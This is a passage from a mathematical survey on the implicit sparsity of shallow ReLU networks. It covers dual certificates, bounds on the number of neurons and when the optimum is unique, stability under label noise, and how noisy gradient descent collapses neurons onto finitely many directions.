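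The penalty has to include the biases. If it doesn't, merging can leave the penalty unchanged, which is why Hanin's minimum-norm interpolators can have arbitrarily many kinks.

The same argument applies to some other penalties. In 2019, Blanc and colleagues studied stochastic gradient descent with fresh random noise added to the label at every step. They found that, among networks that fit the data, the noise biases training towards those whose outputs on the data have small gradients with respect to the weights. Within an activation cone, once each neuron is scaled to minimise the resulting penalty, that penalty is proportional to the neuron's output weight times its root-mean-square output on the training points. Merging neurons in the same cone lowers the penalty unless their output vectors are proportional.

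That does not cover neurons that are active on only a few data points. With inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and labels $1$ and $0$, every neuron with input weights $(1,-s)$ and $s>0$ has the same outputs on these points and the same label-noise penalty, so an optimal measure can spread its mass along the whole arc of the circle in the fourth quadrant. Weight decay has no such tie because it favours shorter weight vectors, which lie closer to the direction $(1,0)$. De Dios and Bruna therefore prove the convexity they need only for neurons whose outputs on the data determine their weights, at least locally.

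### The dual problem

In March 2026, Del Grande and colleagues reached the same conclusion through duality. Their method also shows when the optimal measure is unique and how it changes with noise in the labels.

Suppose that a measure $\mu$ fits all the labels exactly, and choose any numbers $p_1,\dots,p_n$, one for each training point. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^n p_jy_j=\sum_{j=1}^n p_jf_\mu(x_j)=\int\eta\,d\mu,\qquad \eta(w)=\sum_{j=1}^n p_j\max(0,w\cdot x_j).$$

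If $|\eta|\le1$ on the whole sphere, the integral is at most $\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$. Every such $p$ therefore gives a lower bound on the total mass of every interpolating measure. The dual problem is to find the best of these bounds:

$$\max_{p\in\mathbb R^n}\ \sum_{j=1}^n p_jy_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\eta(w)|\le1\ \text{ for every unit vector } w.$$

The dual problem's maximum equals the minimum total mass, a property called strong duality. An optimal $p$ and an optimal $\mu$ must therefore satisfy $\int\eta\,d\mu=\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which requires all of $\mu$'s positive mass to lie where $\eta=1$ and all its negative mass where $\eta=-1$. We call these directions contact points and $\eta$ the dual certificate. A single optimal $p$ restricts every optimal measure to the contact points of its $\eta$.

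With weight decay, write $f$ for the vector of predictions. Two inequalities hold for every $p$ that satisfies the constraint:

$$\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2\ge\lambda\,p\cdot(y-f)-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\|p\|^2,\qquad \lambda\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\ge\lambda\int\eta\,d\mu=\lambda\,p\cdot f .$$

The left one is a rearrangement of $\frac12\|y-f-\lambda p\|^2\ge0$. Adding them gives

$$\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2+\lambda\|\mu\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\ \ge\ \lambda\left(p\cdot y-\tfrac\lambda2\|p\|^2\right).$$

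The dual problem is to maximise the bracket. At the optimum both inequalities become equalities, so the dual variables are the residuals divided by $\lambda$, $p=(y-f)/\lambda$, and $\eta$ is the certificate $g/\lambda$ from earlier sections.

Completing the square shows that the optimal $p$ is the point closest to $y/\lambda$ in the set of points that satisfy the constraint. This set is convex, so the closest point is unique. All optimal measures therefore make the same predictions on the training points, even if they represent different functions.

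For exact interpolation, the dual problem can have several solutions. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the optimal $p$ converges to the one with the smallest norm. *Exact Support Recovery for Sparse Spikes Deconvolution* (2013), a paper on recovering isolated spikes from blurred signals, used the corresponding minimal-norm certificate to study stability under noise. Del Grande and colleagues do the same for networks.

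### At most one contact point inside each cone

Within an activation cone, each term of $\eta$ is either linear or zero, so $\eta(w)=z\cdot w$, where

$$z=\sum_{j\text{ active}}p_jx_j .$$

Suppose that $\eta=1$ at some direction inside the cone. Since $\eta$ never exceeds 1, this direction is a local maximum of $z\cdot w$ on the sphere, and the only local maximum is $z/\|z\|$. Similarly, $\eta=-1$ is possible inside the cone only at $-z/\|z\|$. These two directions are opposite, so they can't both lie in the cone.

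The boundary of a cone consists of faces on which $w\cdot x_i=0$ for one or more inputs. Each face lies in a subspace. On that face $\eta(w)=\tilde z\cdot w$, where $\tilde z$ is the projection of $z$ onto the subspace, so the same argument shows that each face has at most one contact point. There are finitely many cones and faces, so every optimal measure is a finite network.

The argument also determines the directions of the neurons. A neuron inside a cone points along plus or minus $\sum p_jx_j$, summed over the training points on which it is active. With weight decay, the sum weights each of those inputs by its residual.

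### The two-input example

For the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the certificate is

$$\eta(w)=p_1\max(0,w_1)+p_2\max(0,w_2).$$

The bound $|\eta|\le1$ holds on the circle if $|p_1|\le1$, $|p_2|\le1$ and, when $p_1$ and $p_2$ have the same sign, $p_1^2+p_2^2\le1$. The allowed set in the $(p_1,p_2)$ plane consists of two quarter discs, where the signs agree, and two unit squares, where they differ.

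If both labels are 1, the dual problem maximises $p_1+p_2$. The maximum is $\sqrt2$, attained at $p=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ on the arc of a quarter disc. This equals the objective value of the merged neuron from the convex program. In the first quadrant, $\eta$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. In the other quadrants it is at most 0.71. So the only contact point is $w=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which lies inside a cone, and the optimal measure is a single atom of mass $\sqrt2$ at that point.

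If the labels are $1$ and $-1$, the dual problem maximises $p_1-p_2$. The maximum is 2, at the corner $p=(1,-1)$ of a square. There, $\eta(w)=\max(0,w_1)-\max(0,w_2)$, which reaches $1$ only at $(1,0)$ and $-1$ only at $(0,1)$. Both contact points lie on boundaries between quadrants, and the atoms there have masses $1$ and $-1$.

Weight decay leaves both certificates unchanged. The allowed point closest to $(1,1)/\lambda$ is still $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ for $\lambda\le\sqrt2$, and the one closest to $(1,-1)/\lambda$ is still the corner for $\lambda\le1$. The predictions are $y-\lambda p$, so increasing $\lambda$ within these ranges shrinks only the masses.

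### How many atoms there can be

On each training point, a neuron can be active, inactive or exactly at its kink. This gives at most $3^n$ cones and faces, and so at most $3^n$ atoms. Del Grande and colleagues also state a finer bound,

$$\max_{0\le k\le n}\binom nk\,\Xi(n-k,\,d-k),$$

where $\Xi(a,b)$ is the number of cones into which $a$ hyperplanes through the origin divide $b$-dimensional space. The term for a given $k$ counts the faces on which exactly $k$ inputs are at the kink, and $k=0$ counts the cones themselves.

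Their proof justifies the sum of these terms, but taking the maximum instead would need a further argument. The proof shows that if a cone or face has a contact point, no face on its boundary has another one. But a contact point inside one cone can coexist with a contact point on the boundary of a different cone. In the paper's main experiment, one atom lies inside a cone and two lie on boundaries.

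The stated bound is still correct, because a different count gives a smaller bound. Let $P$ be the number of cones. As with atoms, a cone together with its boundary contains either one interior contact point or at most two boundary ones. If $\eta$ were $1$ at two directions of the same cone, it would exceed $1$ between them, and a cone with an interior contact point cannot also contain one of the opposite sign. Each boundary contact point belongs to at least two cones, so we can assign half of it to each of two cones. No cone then receives more than one contact point in total, so there are at most $P$ contact points.

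If some cone is inactive on every training point, $\eta$ is zero there and the bound falls to $P-1$. Such a cone always exists if the inputs include the constant 1, since a neuron with a large enough negative bias is never active.

| Bound | 5 points in the plane | 10 independent inputs, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $3^n$ | 243 | 59,049 |
| Sum over cones and faces | 20 | 59,048 |
| Maximum given by Del Grande and colleagues | 10 | 15,360 |
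| Cones on which some point is active | 9 | 1,023 |
| Atoms in the sparsest minimiser | at most 5 | at most 10 |

(The column for five points assumes that no two of them lie on the same line through the origin and that some direction is inactive on all of them.)

Liang and colleagues prove the bound $P-1$ for networks trained with noise and compare it with the maximum for generic data. They calculate that with 20 real inputs and at least 41 training points, the maximum is more than 2,000 times the bound.

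### When the optimal measure is unique

Finitely many atoms don't imply a single solution. Del Grande and colleagues give two conditions that together make an optimal measure unique:

- The certificate satisfies $|\eta|<1$ everywhere except at the atoms.
- The atoms' output vectors on the training points are linearly independent.

Under the condition on $\eta$, every optimal measure has its mass at the same $N$ directions. By linear independence, only one choice of masses gives the right predictions, so the optimal measure is unique. This result is a special case of a theorem in *A General Theory for Exact Sparse Representation Recovery in Convex Optimization* (2023). The condition is easier to check for ReLU networks than in general, because each cone or face has at most one candidate contact point. The number of candidates is therefore finite, though it may be enormous.

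Sometimes the activation patterns alone prove that the atoms' outputs are linearly independent. The patterns of the $N$ atoms form the rows of a matrix of zeros and ones, and any $N$ of its columns form a square matrix. The determinant of this square matrix is a sum of products with plus and minus signs, and the permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. If, for some choice of columns, the determinant is non-zero and its absolute value equals the permanent, then all the non-zero products have the same sign in the determinant. They still can't cancel when the neurons' actual outputs, which are positive, replace the ones, so the outputs are independent. In the example with labels $1$ and $-1$, each atom is active on a different input, so the matrix is the identity, and its determinant and permanent are both 1. The test can fail even if the outputs are independent.

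Three inputs are enough to lose uniqueness. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be unit vectors in the plane at angles of 120 degrees to each other, with no appended constant, and let all three labels be 1. The dual solution is $p=(1,1,1)$, with value 3, and $\eta$ reaches 1 at six directions: the three inputs and their opposites. A neuron along $x_1$ outputs $(1,0,0)$, while one along $-x_1$ outputs $(0,\frac12,\frac12)$. The following measures all fit the labels with total mass 3:

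- mass 1 at each of the three inputs,
- mass 1 at each of their opposites,
- mass 1 at $x_1$ and mass 2 at $-x_1$.

Every average of these measures is also optimal, and some averages have all six atoms. The three lines $w\cdot x_j=0$ divide the plane into six cones, and no direction is inactive on all three inputs, so this example attains the bound of $P$ atoms. The solutions also give different predictions away from the training points. At $-x_1$, the network with a neuron for each input predicts 1, while the one with two neurons predicts 2. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* also constructs data with a continuum of optimal solutions.

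Since these networks all have the same total mass, the penalty doesn't favour the one with the fewest neurons. De Dios and Bruna left open the question of which data sets give the same solutions whether one minimises total mass or the number of atoms. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) changes the penalty, replacing each neuron's absolute mass by its $p$-th power for some $p$ between 0 and 1. (This $p$ is unrelated to the dual variables.) In the example, three neurons of mass 1 still have a penalty of 3, while two neurons of mass 1 and 2 have a penalty of only $1+2^p$, which is 2.41 for $p=\frac12$. The paper proves that for every data set, if $p$ is small enough, every interpolating network that minimises this penalty has the fewest possible neurons. But the penalty is no longer convex. The proof reduces the problem to minimising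 a strictly concave function over a polytope, and such a problem can have many local minima.

### Small weight decay and noisy labels

The uniqueness conditions apply to exact labels and exact interpolation. In practice $\lambda$ is positive and labels contain errors, so Del Grande and colleagues ask whether the number of atoms stays the same when $\lambda$ and the label errors are small. Let $\mu_0$ be the interpolating measure of least total mass for the exact labels, with $N$ atoms, and let $\zeta$ be the vector of label errors.

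Their theorem assumes that $\mu_0$ satisfies the two uniqueness conditions, with $\eta$ the minimal-norm certificate, and that any atoms on boundaries satisfy a further condition described below. There are then positive constants $\lambda_0$ and $\alpha$ such that whenever

$$0<\lambda\le\lambda_0\quad\text{and}\quad\|\zeta\|\le\alpha\lambda,$$

every optimal measure for the noisy labels has exactly $N$ atoms, with the same signs as before. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, their masses and directions converge to those of $\mu_0$. The theorem gives no formula for $\lambda_0$ or $\alpha$.

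The two-input example shows why the noise has to be small compared with $\lambda$. If the true labels are $1$ and $0$, the optimal measure has one atom, at $(1,0)$. Suppose an error changes the second label to $-0.01$. A negative neuron at $(0,1)$ can fit this error, but weight decay shrinks its mass towards zero by up to $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.02$, the mass shrinks to zero and the measure still has one atom. With $\lambda=0.005$, the network gains a second neuron of mass $-0.005$.

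The proof follows the contact points:

1. For small $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, the dual solution $p$ for the noisy problem is close to the minimal-norm solution for the exact one, so the two certificates are close everywhere on the sphere.
2. Away from the old atoms the exact certificate stays below 1 in absolute value, so the new one does too. New contact points can appear only near old atoms.
3. Near an atom inside a cone, $\eta$ is a single linear function, which allows at most one contact point.
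4. No atom can disappear, because the optimal measures converge to $\mu_0$ and each atom of $\mu_0$ has non-zero mass.

In signal processing, step 3 usually requires the extra assumption that the certificate has a non-zero second derivative at each spike. Inside an activation cone, this always holds. Since $z$ has length 1 at a contact point, $\eta$ is plus or minus the cosine of the angle to the atom, and its second derivative there is $\mp1$. De Dios and Bruna had already pointed out that Chizat's convergence theorem for gradient descent requires such curvature, among other properties, although the theorem excludes the ReLU.

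An atom on a boundary needs an extra condition because several linear pieces of $\eta$ meet there. Each piece has a peak, the direction $\tilde z/\|\tilde z\|$ at which its linear function would be largest on the sphere if the piece extended that far. The condition is that the peaks of all the pieces meeting at the atom are different. Otherwise, a small change in $p$ might create two contact points close together in different pieces, and the atom could split.

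This condition is stricter than necessary, because it fails in the example with labels $1$ and $-1$ even though both atoms are stable. It fails at the atom $(1,0)$ because the piece in the fourth quadrant is $\eta(w)=w_1$, whose peak is $(1,0)$, and the piece along the boundary has the same peak. The atoms are stable because small label errors leave $p$ at the corner $(1,-1)$ of the allowed set, so the directions don't change.

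### How far the atoms move

If all the atoms lie inside cones, Del Grande and colleagues also prove a rate. The optimal measure for the noisy labels is then unique, and within the same range of noise,

$$|c_i-c_i^0|=O(\lambda),\qquad \|w_i-w_i^0\|=O(\lambda),$$

where $c_i$ and $w_i$ are the mass and direction of atom $i$ and the superscript marks their values in $\mu_0$.

The rate requires a rank condition. Each atom has one mass and $d-1$ coordinates for its direction on the sphere, which makes $Nd$ numbers in total. The proof builds a matrix with $Nd$ rows and $n$ columns. For each atom it contains one row with the neuron's outputs on the training points and $d-1$ rows with the derivatives of those outputs as the neuron turns. All the rows must be linearly independent. A matrix with $n$ columns has at most $n$ independent rows, so the condition requires

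$$n\ge Nd .$$

If the condition holds, any small change to the atoms' masses and directions changes the predictions to first order. The masses and directions are then smooth functions of $\lambda$ and $\zeta$, by the implicit function theorem.

This is much more restrictive than the general bound of $n$ atoms. With 20 real inputs and a constant, the condition requires at least 210 training points for ten atoms. The condition is again sufficient but not necessary. For example, it fails for a single training point in three dimensions with a positive label, since $n=1$ and $Nd=3$, but the only atom still always points towards the input and its mass changes linearly with the label.

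For a fixed $\lambda$, a shorter argument without the rank condition shows that the directions change at most linearly with the noise. The dual solution $p$ is the closest point to $y/\lambda$ in a convex set, and projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them. Label errors $\zeta$ therefore move $p$ by at most $\|\zeta\|/\lambda$. An atom inside a cone points along $\pm z$, which is linear in $p$, so for small errors its direction changes by at most a constant times $\|\zeta\|/\lambda$. If the noise is as large as $\alpha\lambda$, this bound is a constant times $\alpha$ and doesn't shrink with $\lambda$, whereas the rank condition gives a better rate.

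### Experiments in the plane

Del Grande and colleagues tested the theory on five training points in the plane, $(0.2,-0.1)$, $(1,0.3)$, $(1,0)$, $(-0.4,0.9)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, with labels $0.8$, $-0.1$, $0.3$, $-1.2$ and $1$. They started from 100,000 random atoms, trained the masses and directions with Adam and set $\lambda=0.03$. Every 200 steps they deleted all atoms with absolute mass below 0.01. Three atoms were left:

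| Direction | Mass | Position |
|---|---|---|
| $(-0.163,\ 0.987)$ | $1.312$ | inside a cone |
| $(0.287,\ -0.958)$ | $1.256$ | on the boundary for the input $(1,0.3)$ |
| $(-0.708,\ 0.706)$ | $-2.577$ | on the boundary for the input $(0.5,0.5)$ |

Deleting small atoms can remove finely spread mass, so the number of atoms left is, on its own, weak evidence that the optimum is sparse. The certificate is a better test, and the paper plots one that stays between $-1$ and $1$ and reaches $\pm 1$ only at the three atoms.

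The published numbers pass this test for $\lambda=0.075$, but not for $\lambda=0.03$, in the objective as the paper writes it. The residuals are about $0.61$, $-0.27$, $-0.06$, $-0.08$ and $0.46$. Dividing them by $0.03$ gives $\eta\approx2.5$ at the positive atoms and $-2.5$ at the negative one, whereas dividing by $0.075$ gives $1$ and $-1$ up to rounding. The code probably averages the squared errors over the five points instead of taking half their sum, which would multiply the effective $\lambda$ by $\frac52$. The results still agree with the theory at this larger $\lambda$.

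They then solved the problem for 11 values of $\lambda$ between 1 and $5\times10^{-7}$. The number of atoms increased as $\lambda$ fell, but stayed below their bound of 10.

The stability test uses different data because the three-atom solution can't satisfy the assumptions behind the rate. Two of its atoms lie on boundaries, and three atoms in the plane would need at least six training points. With the inputs $(0.2,-0.1)$, $(1,-2)$, $(1,0.2)$, $(-0.4,-0.2)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, the same labels and $\lambda=0.2$, the solution has two atoms, both inside cones. Then $Nd=4$, and the smallest singular value of the matrix is 0.365, so its four rows are linearly independent.

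The researchers added label errors with lengths between 0.0005 and 0.0024. Both atoms survived, and the errors in their masses and directions grew linearly with the noise. This confirms the linear response for a fixed $\lambda$ and errors up to about 1% of $\lambda$, but doesn't test how the solution approaches $\mu_0$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

### Certificates for comparing two networks

In November 2026, Li and colleagues used dual certificates to show that networks that are close as functions can't have very different norms. This is the main step in their proof that if minimum-norm interpolators converge fast, the target has a finite norm.

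Suppose that two networks $g$ and $h$ use neurons from the same finite list, each scaled to cost 1, and that both achieve the least cost for their functions. The certificate is now a function $q$ on the input space. Its inner product with every neuron on the list, meaning the integral of their product over the unit ball, is at most 1 in absolute value, and its inner product with $g$ equals $\|g\|$. Its inner product with $h$ is then at most $\|h\|$, so

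$$\|g\|-\|h\|\ \le\ \langle q,\,g-h\rangle\ \le\ \|q\|_{L_2}\,\|g-h\|_{L_2}.$$

If successive interpolators approach each other quickly enough, these differences have a finite sum and the norms stay bounded. The required rate depends on the size of $q$. Li and colleagues prove that for $M$ linearly independent neurons, some certificate has size at most $\sqrt{M/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the neurons. This bound is large if there are many neurons or if some neuron is almost a linear combination of the others, so their theorem has to limit both.

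## Noisy gradient descent and the collapse onto a few neurons (2022 to 2026)

By 2021, theorists knew that with weight decay every optimal measure is a finite network, but they didn't know whether training reaches one. Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes that the flow converges, and it excludes the ordinary ReLU on a finite training set. For smoothed neurons, adding a little random noise to the weights at every step removes the need to assume convergence. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli used such noise to study very wide networks with one real input in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (2021). They proved that as the noise vanishes, the trained function has at most three kinks between neighbouring training points. In July 2026, Liang and colleagues extended the result to any number of inputs and showed that the neurons gather along finitely many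 directions.

### Noise as an entropy term

Write $\theta=(a,w)$ for the weights of a neuron, $\rho$ for the distribution of all neurons and $V_\rho$ for the potential that each neuron descends under gradient flow. Noisy gradient descent with step size $s$ updates each neuron by

$$\theta_j\;\leftarrow\;\theta_j-s\,\nabla V_\rho(\theta_j)+\sqrt{2s/\beta}\;\xi_j,$$

where $\xi_j$ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Physicists call $1/\beta$ the temperature. The papers also compute each gradient from a single random training point, but with many neurons and small steps this second source of randomness averages out.

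Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that in this limit the noise adds a diffusion term to the flow of mass:

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\operatorname{div}(\rho_t\nabla V_{\rho_t})+\frac1\beta\,\Delta\rho_t .$$

This flow is steepest descent, in the Wasserstein distance, on the free energy

$$F(\rho)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_\rho(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac\lambda2\int\big(a^2+\|w\|^2\big)\,d\rho+\frac1\beta\int\rho\log\rho\;d\theta .$$

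The papers average the squared errors over the data, so multiplying their $\lambda$ and $1/\beta$ by $n$ gives the constants used here. The first term measures the fit to the labels. The second is weight decay, which also stops the noise from carrying neurons to infinity. The third is minus the entropy of $\rho$, divided by $\beta$, and minimising it spreads the neurons out. This third term is infinite for any distribution with finitely many atoms, so at a positive temperature the best distribution is never a finite network, and sparsity can appear only in the limit of vanishing noise.

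The first two terms are convex in $\rho$ and the third is strictly convex, so the free energy can't have two minimisers. At the minimiser, moving a little mass from one place to another must leave $F$ unchanged to first order. This means that $V_\rho+\frac1\beta\log\rho$ is constant, or

$$\rho(\theta)=\frac1Z\,e^{-\beta V_\rho(\theta)},$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. This is the Boltzmann fixed-point equation, named after the formula for how particles at a given temperature distribute themselves in a potential. The equation is implicit, because $V_\rho$ depends on $\rho$. But it depends on $\rho$ only through the $n$ residuals, so those $n$ numbers determine the whole distribution.

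### Why noisy training converges

Without noise, the flow can stop at distributions that are not optimal. With noise, the free energy falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dF}{dt}=\int\Big\|\nabla\Big(V_{\rho_t}+\frac1\beta\log\rho_t\Big)\Big\|^2d\rho_t .$$

Diffusion keeps the density positive everywhere, so this rate is zero only if the bracket is constant over the whole weight space. This condition is the Boltzmann equation. In the two-point example, noise pushes some neurons into the cone that contains north, which gradient flow started at the network for $|x|$ never reaches.

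Mei and colleagues prove that the flow converges to the unique minimiser from almost any initial distribution that has a density and finite free energy. They assume positive weight decay and neurons whose outputs are bounded and smooth in the weights. The weight decay is needed because, if $\lambda$ were zero, $V_\rho$ would be bounded for such neurons and $e^{-\beta V_\rho}$ would have an infinite integral over weight space. They have no comparably general result without noise, because the outcome can then depend on the initial weights. In one experiment, they trained 800 neurons with a non-monotone activation function to separate two Gaussian classes with the same mean, and training ended at a low or a high error depending only on the scale of the initial weights.

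The guarantee allows very slow training. Coming within a fixed distance of the best penalised error requires a temperature of at most order $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of weights per neuron. The training time $T$ doesn't depend on the width, but the proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with $D$, and Mei and colleagues say that examples of this exist. The theorem also requires a width that grows exponentially with $T$. Shevchenko and colleagues add that the time can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if there are several separate regions of low error.

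### What remains when the noise vanishes

The Boltzmann equation shows which neurons survive at low temperature. As in the previous section, let $p_i=r_i/\lambda$ and $\eta(u)=\sum_i p_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)$, which is the dual certificate at an optimal measure. For a neuron with input weights $w=su$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $s$ its length, completing the square gives

$$V_\rho=\frac\lambda2\Big[\big(a-s\,\eta(u)\big)^2+s^2\big(1-\eta(u)^2\big)\Big].$$

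In a direction where $|\eta|<1$, the potential rises with $s$, and typical values of $s$ are of order $1/\sqrt{\beta\lambda(1-\eta^2)}$. This goes to zero with the temperature, so these neurons contribute nothing in the limit. If $|\eta|$ exceeded 1 somewhere, the potential of a ReLU neuron would fall without limit as the neuron grew in that direction. Neurons can keep weights of a fixed size only where $|\eta|=1$, and there the first square forces $a$ to be close to $s\,\eta(u)=\pm s$. The surviving neurons are therefore balanced, and their output weights have the same sign as $\eta$.

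These are the optimality conditions for the convex problem over measures. So if the distributions converge well enough as the noise vanishes, their limit is an optimal measure. The argument that bounds the number of contact points of a certificate then also bounds the number of neuron directions.

The proofs must handle the directions where $|\eta|\ge1$ before the limit, which Shevchenko and colleagues call the cluster set. They replace the ReLU with a smoothed version that levels off at about $2m^2$, and cap the other weights at $m$. With one real input, if the cluster set covers a length $\ell$ of the input line, its neurons contribute at least order $\ell\,m^2/\sqrt\beta$ to the normalising constant $Z$. But $Z$ is at most of order $e^{C\beta}$ for some constant $C$, so the cluster set must shrink to isolated points, provided that $m$ grows exponentially with $\beta$.

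### Three kinks between neighbouring points

With one real input, the curvature $f''(x)$ comes from the neurons whose kink is at $x$. If $x$ lies between two neighbouring training points, such a neuron is active either on all the points to its right or on all the points to its left. For a right-active neuron, the condition $|\eta|<1$ becomes

$$1+x^2-(Ax-B)^2>0,\qquad A=\sum_{x_i>x}p_i,\quad B=\sum_{x_i>x}p_ix_i ,$$

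and there is a similar condition for left-active neurons. Wherever both hold, Shevchenko and colleagues show that for fixed $\lambda$ the curvature shrinks at least as fast as $1/\beta$. The limiting function is therefore a straight line except at the points where one of the conditions fails.

Right-active and left-active neurons belong to two opposite activation cones. As in the previous section, each cone has either one contact point in its interior or at most two on its boundary, where the kinks lie on the training points. A gap can therefore have at most three kinks, and if it has three, two are at its ends. Liang and colleagues add that at most two kinks lie at or beyond the outermost training points, and if there are two, they are exactly at those points.

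When biases are not penalised, the function that joins neighbouring training points with straight lines is one of the minimum-norm interpolants. Here the biases are penalised too, so the best function may have to bend between training points. In an example from Shevchenko and colleagues, the inputs are $-10$ and $10$, both with label 2. The V-shaped function $|x|/5$ fits both labels with total mass $0.4$, so its penalty is $0.4\lambda$. (The paper gives half of this because of an arithmetic error.) Any function that is straight between the two points has an objective of at least $1.5\lambda$ if $\lambda\le1$, so the trained function must have a kink between them.

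They also trained networks of 500 neurons on several small data sets. In one series without weight decay, the learned function was smooth at a temperature of $0.005$, nearly piecewise linear at $10^{-4}$ and piecewise linear without noise. The plots looked identical with up to 5,000 neurons and with different initial weights. But the function didn't always have the fewest possible kinks, and in one case it had two when one would have fitted the data.

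### Several inputs

With several inputs, the training points no longer divide the input space into gaps, and the region where the curvature might survive can have a complicated shape. Liang and colleagues avoid both problems by working in the space of input weights, which the training points still divide into activation cones. Within each cone, $\eta(u)=z\cdot u$ for a single vector $z$, so the condition $|\eta|\ge1$ describes a simple set:

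- a double cone around the line through $z$ if $\|z\|>1$,
- the line itself if $\|z\|=1$,
- only the origin if $\|z\|<1$.

As the noise vanishes, the parts of these sets that lie in their own activation cones shrink to finitely many directions. The neurons whose kinks pass through an input $x$ have weights on the hyperplane $w\cdot x=0$. If this hyperplane contains none of the limiting directions, the second derivatives of the function at $x$ vanish in the limit. The limiting function is therefore affine on each region between the finitely many hyperplanes where neurons with those directions have their kinks.

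Let $\mathcal P$ be the number of ways a hyperplane can separate the training inputs into two unordered groups. Liang and colleagues prove that there are at most $2\mathcal P-1$ limiting directions. Each separation gives two activation patterns, because a neuron can be active on either side. The number of activation cones is therefore $P=2\mathcal P$, so this is the bound $P-1$ from the previous section.

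A second theorem shows that all the input weights, including the biases, end up on at most $2\mathcal P-1$ rays from the origin. Neurons on the same ray act like one neuron, so the effective width collapses to at most this number, even though the network is infinitely wide. The affine pieces alone don't imply this alignment, because most neurons could keep their initial directions while training selects a few of them through the output weights, or the contributions of many neurons could cancel.

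A third theorem rules out redundant directions. Each direction has an activation pattern, which specifies whether each training point is on the neuron's active side, on its inactive side or exactly at the kink. No two directions have the same pattern, and moving some points onto the kink can't turn one direction's pattern into another's. Every direction is active on at least one training point.

### Kink positions for two points

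Finding the actual directions requires the residuals, which are hard to calculate in general. Liang and colleagues work out the possible positions for two inputs that are mirror images of each other. When each input is a single real number, the two inputs are $-r$ and $r$.

If both labels are equal, the only possible kinks are at $\pm1/r$, and there are none until $r$ reaches $\sqrt3$. A unit of mass at north adds 2 to the sum of the two predictions, while a unit of mass aligned with one of the appended inputs $(\pm r,1)$ adds $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ when $r\ge1$. For $r<\sqrt3$ north is therefore the better direction, and the function is constant, as in the running example with $r=1$. For the data with $r=10$, the kinks are at $\pm0.1$. With small $\lambda$ the function looks like a V with a flat bottom of width $0.2$ at a height of about $0.04$. The flat bottom lowers the mass needed to fit the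 labels from $0.4$ to $0.398$.

If the labels are opposite, such as $1$ and $-1$, the function can have kinks only at the training points for $r\le1$ and only at $\pm1/r$ for $r>1$. The function is twice as steep between the two kinks as outside them.

### Experiments with 1,000 neurons

Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine points with two real inputs each, using a weight-decay strength of $0.01$ in their convention. After two million steps, some neurons had weights close to zero and the others pointed in a few directions. They discarded neurons whose input weights had length below $10^{-8}$ and grouped the rest with a standard clustering algorithm. Neurons in the same group were within about $0.045$ degrees of each other, and the directions were consistent with the rules on redundancy.

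This run used no Gaussian noise, although the theorem guarantees convergence only with noise. The outcome matched the prediction, but its cause is unclear because the initial weights were small, with a standard deviation of $0.001$, and early alignment can gather neurons along a few directions from such a start without noise. Another series of experiments added noise and varied its level, or temperature. The trained functions were smooth at high temperatures and approached piecewise affine functions as the temperature fell. They remained piecewise affine when the strength of weight decay was changed, but stronger decay made them flatter.

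### What the theorems assume

The limits come in a fixed order. First the width goes to infinity and the step size to zero, then the training time goes to infinity, then the smoothing disappears, and finally the temperature goes to zero while the truncation level $m$ grows exponentially with $\beta$. Shevchenko and colleagues note that some of these limits can't be exchanged, so the theorems don't directly cover a finite ReLU network trained without noise.

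It also isn't known whether the functions converge to a single limit as the noise vanishes, because at zero temperature the free energy loses its strictly convex term and can have several minimisers. Liang and colleagues therefore work with subsequences. They prove that every sequence of temperatures going to zero has a subsequence along which the trained functions converge. Their proof that the neurons align also requires the weight distributions to converge in the Wasserstein distance. This rules out, for example, an ever smaller fraction of neurons with ever larger weights that together carry a fixed share of the mass. They prove only a weaker form of convergence along subsequences, so the alignment theorem rests on an assumption that nobody has verified in general.

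The results of Liang and colleagues also require the weight decay $\lambda$ to stay positive in the limit. The one-dimensional theorem of Shevchenko and colleagues lets $\lambda$ go to zero if it does so slowly enough that $\beta\lambda^{7/4}$ goes to infinity. Under these conditions, both papers allow almost any training data and initial distribution, whereas earlier proofs that regression training ends with few distinct neurons needed special data.

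### How strong the bound is

For nine points in general position in the plane, Liang and colleagues' bound is 73 directions. They read de Dios and Bruna's proof as giving 74 atoms for an optimal measure, and Del Grande and colleagues' formula gives 144. The count of contact points in the previous section also gives 73 for every optimal measure, so the improvement doesn't come from the noise. The sparsest optimal measure needs at most nine atoms.

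Noise doesn't generally select the sparsest optimum. In the previous section's example of three inputs at 120 degrees to each other, with equal labels and no biases, one optimal measure has two atoms and others have three or more. Rotating the plane by 120 degrees only permutes the inputs, so it leaves the free energy unchanged. Because the minimiser is unique at every positive temperature, the rotation must leave it unchanged too, and the same holds for any limit as the temperature goes to zero. The rotation changes the two-atom measure, so the limit has at least three neurons.

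A bound on the number of neurons also does little to limit the error on new data if the bound grows with the training set. For 1,000 points in general position in the plane, the bound is about one million, while 1,000 neurons are enough to fit any labels, including pure noise. For regression, even a fixed number of pieces would not guarantee a small error on new data, because the pieces can be arbitrarily steep. Liang and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 result by Safran and colleagues on classification with one real input, where a small network generates the labels. The number of pieces in the trained function then depends on the size of that network and not on the number of training points. This is enough for a guarantee on new data because the classification error depends only on the sign of the output.

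For regression, weight decay provides the missing control. Liang and colleagues prove that the slope of the limiting function is at most

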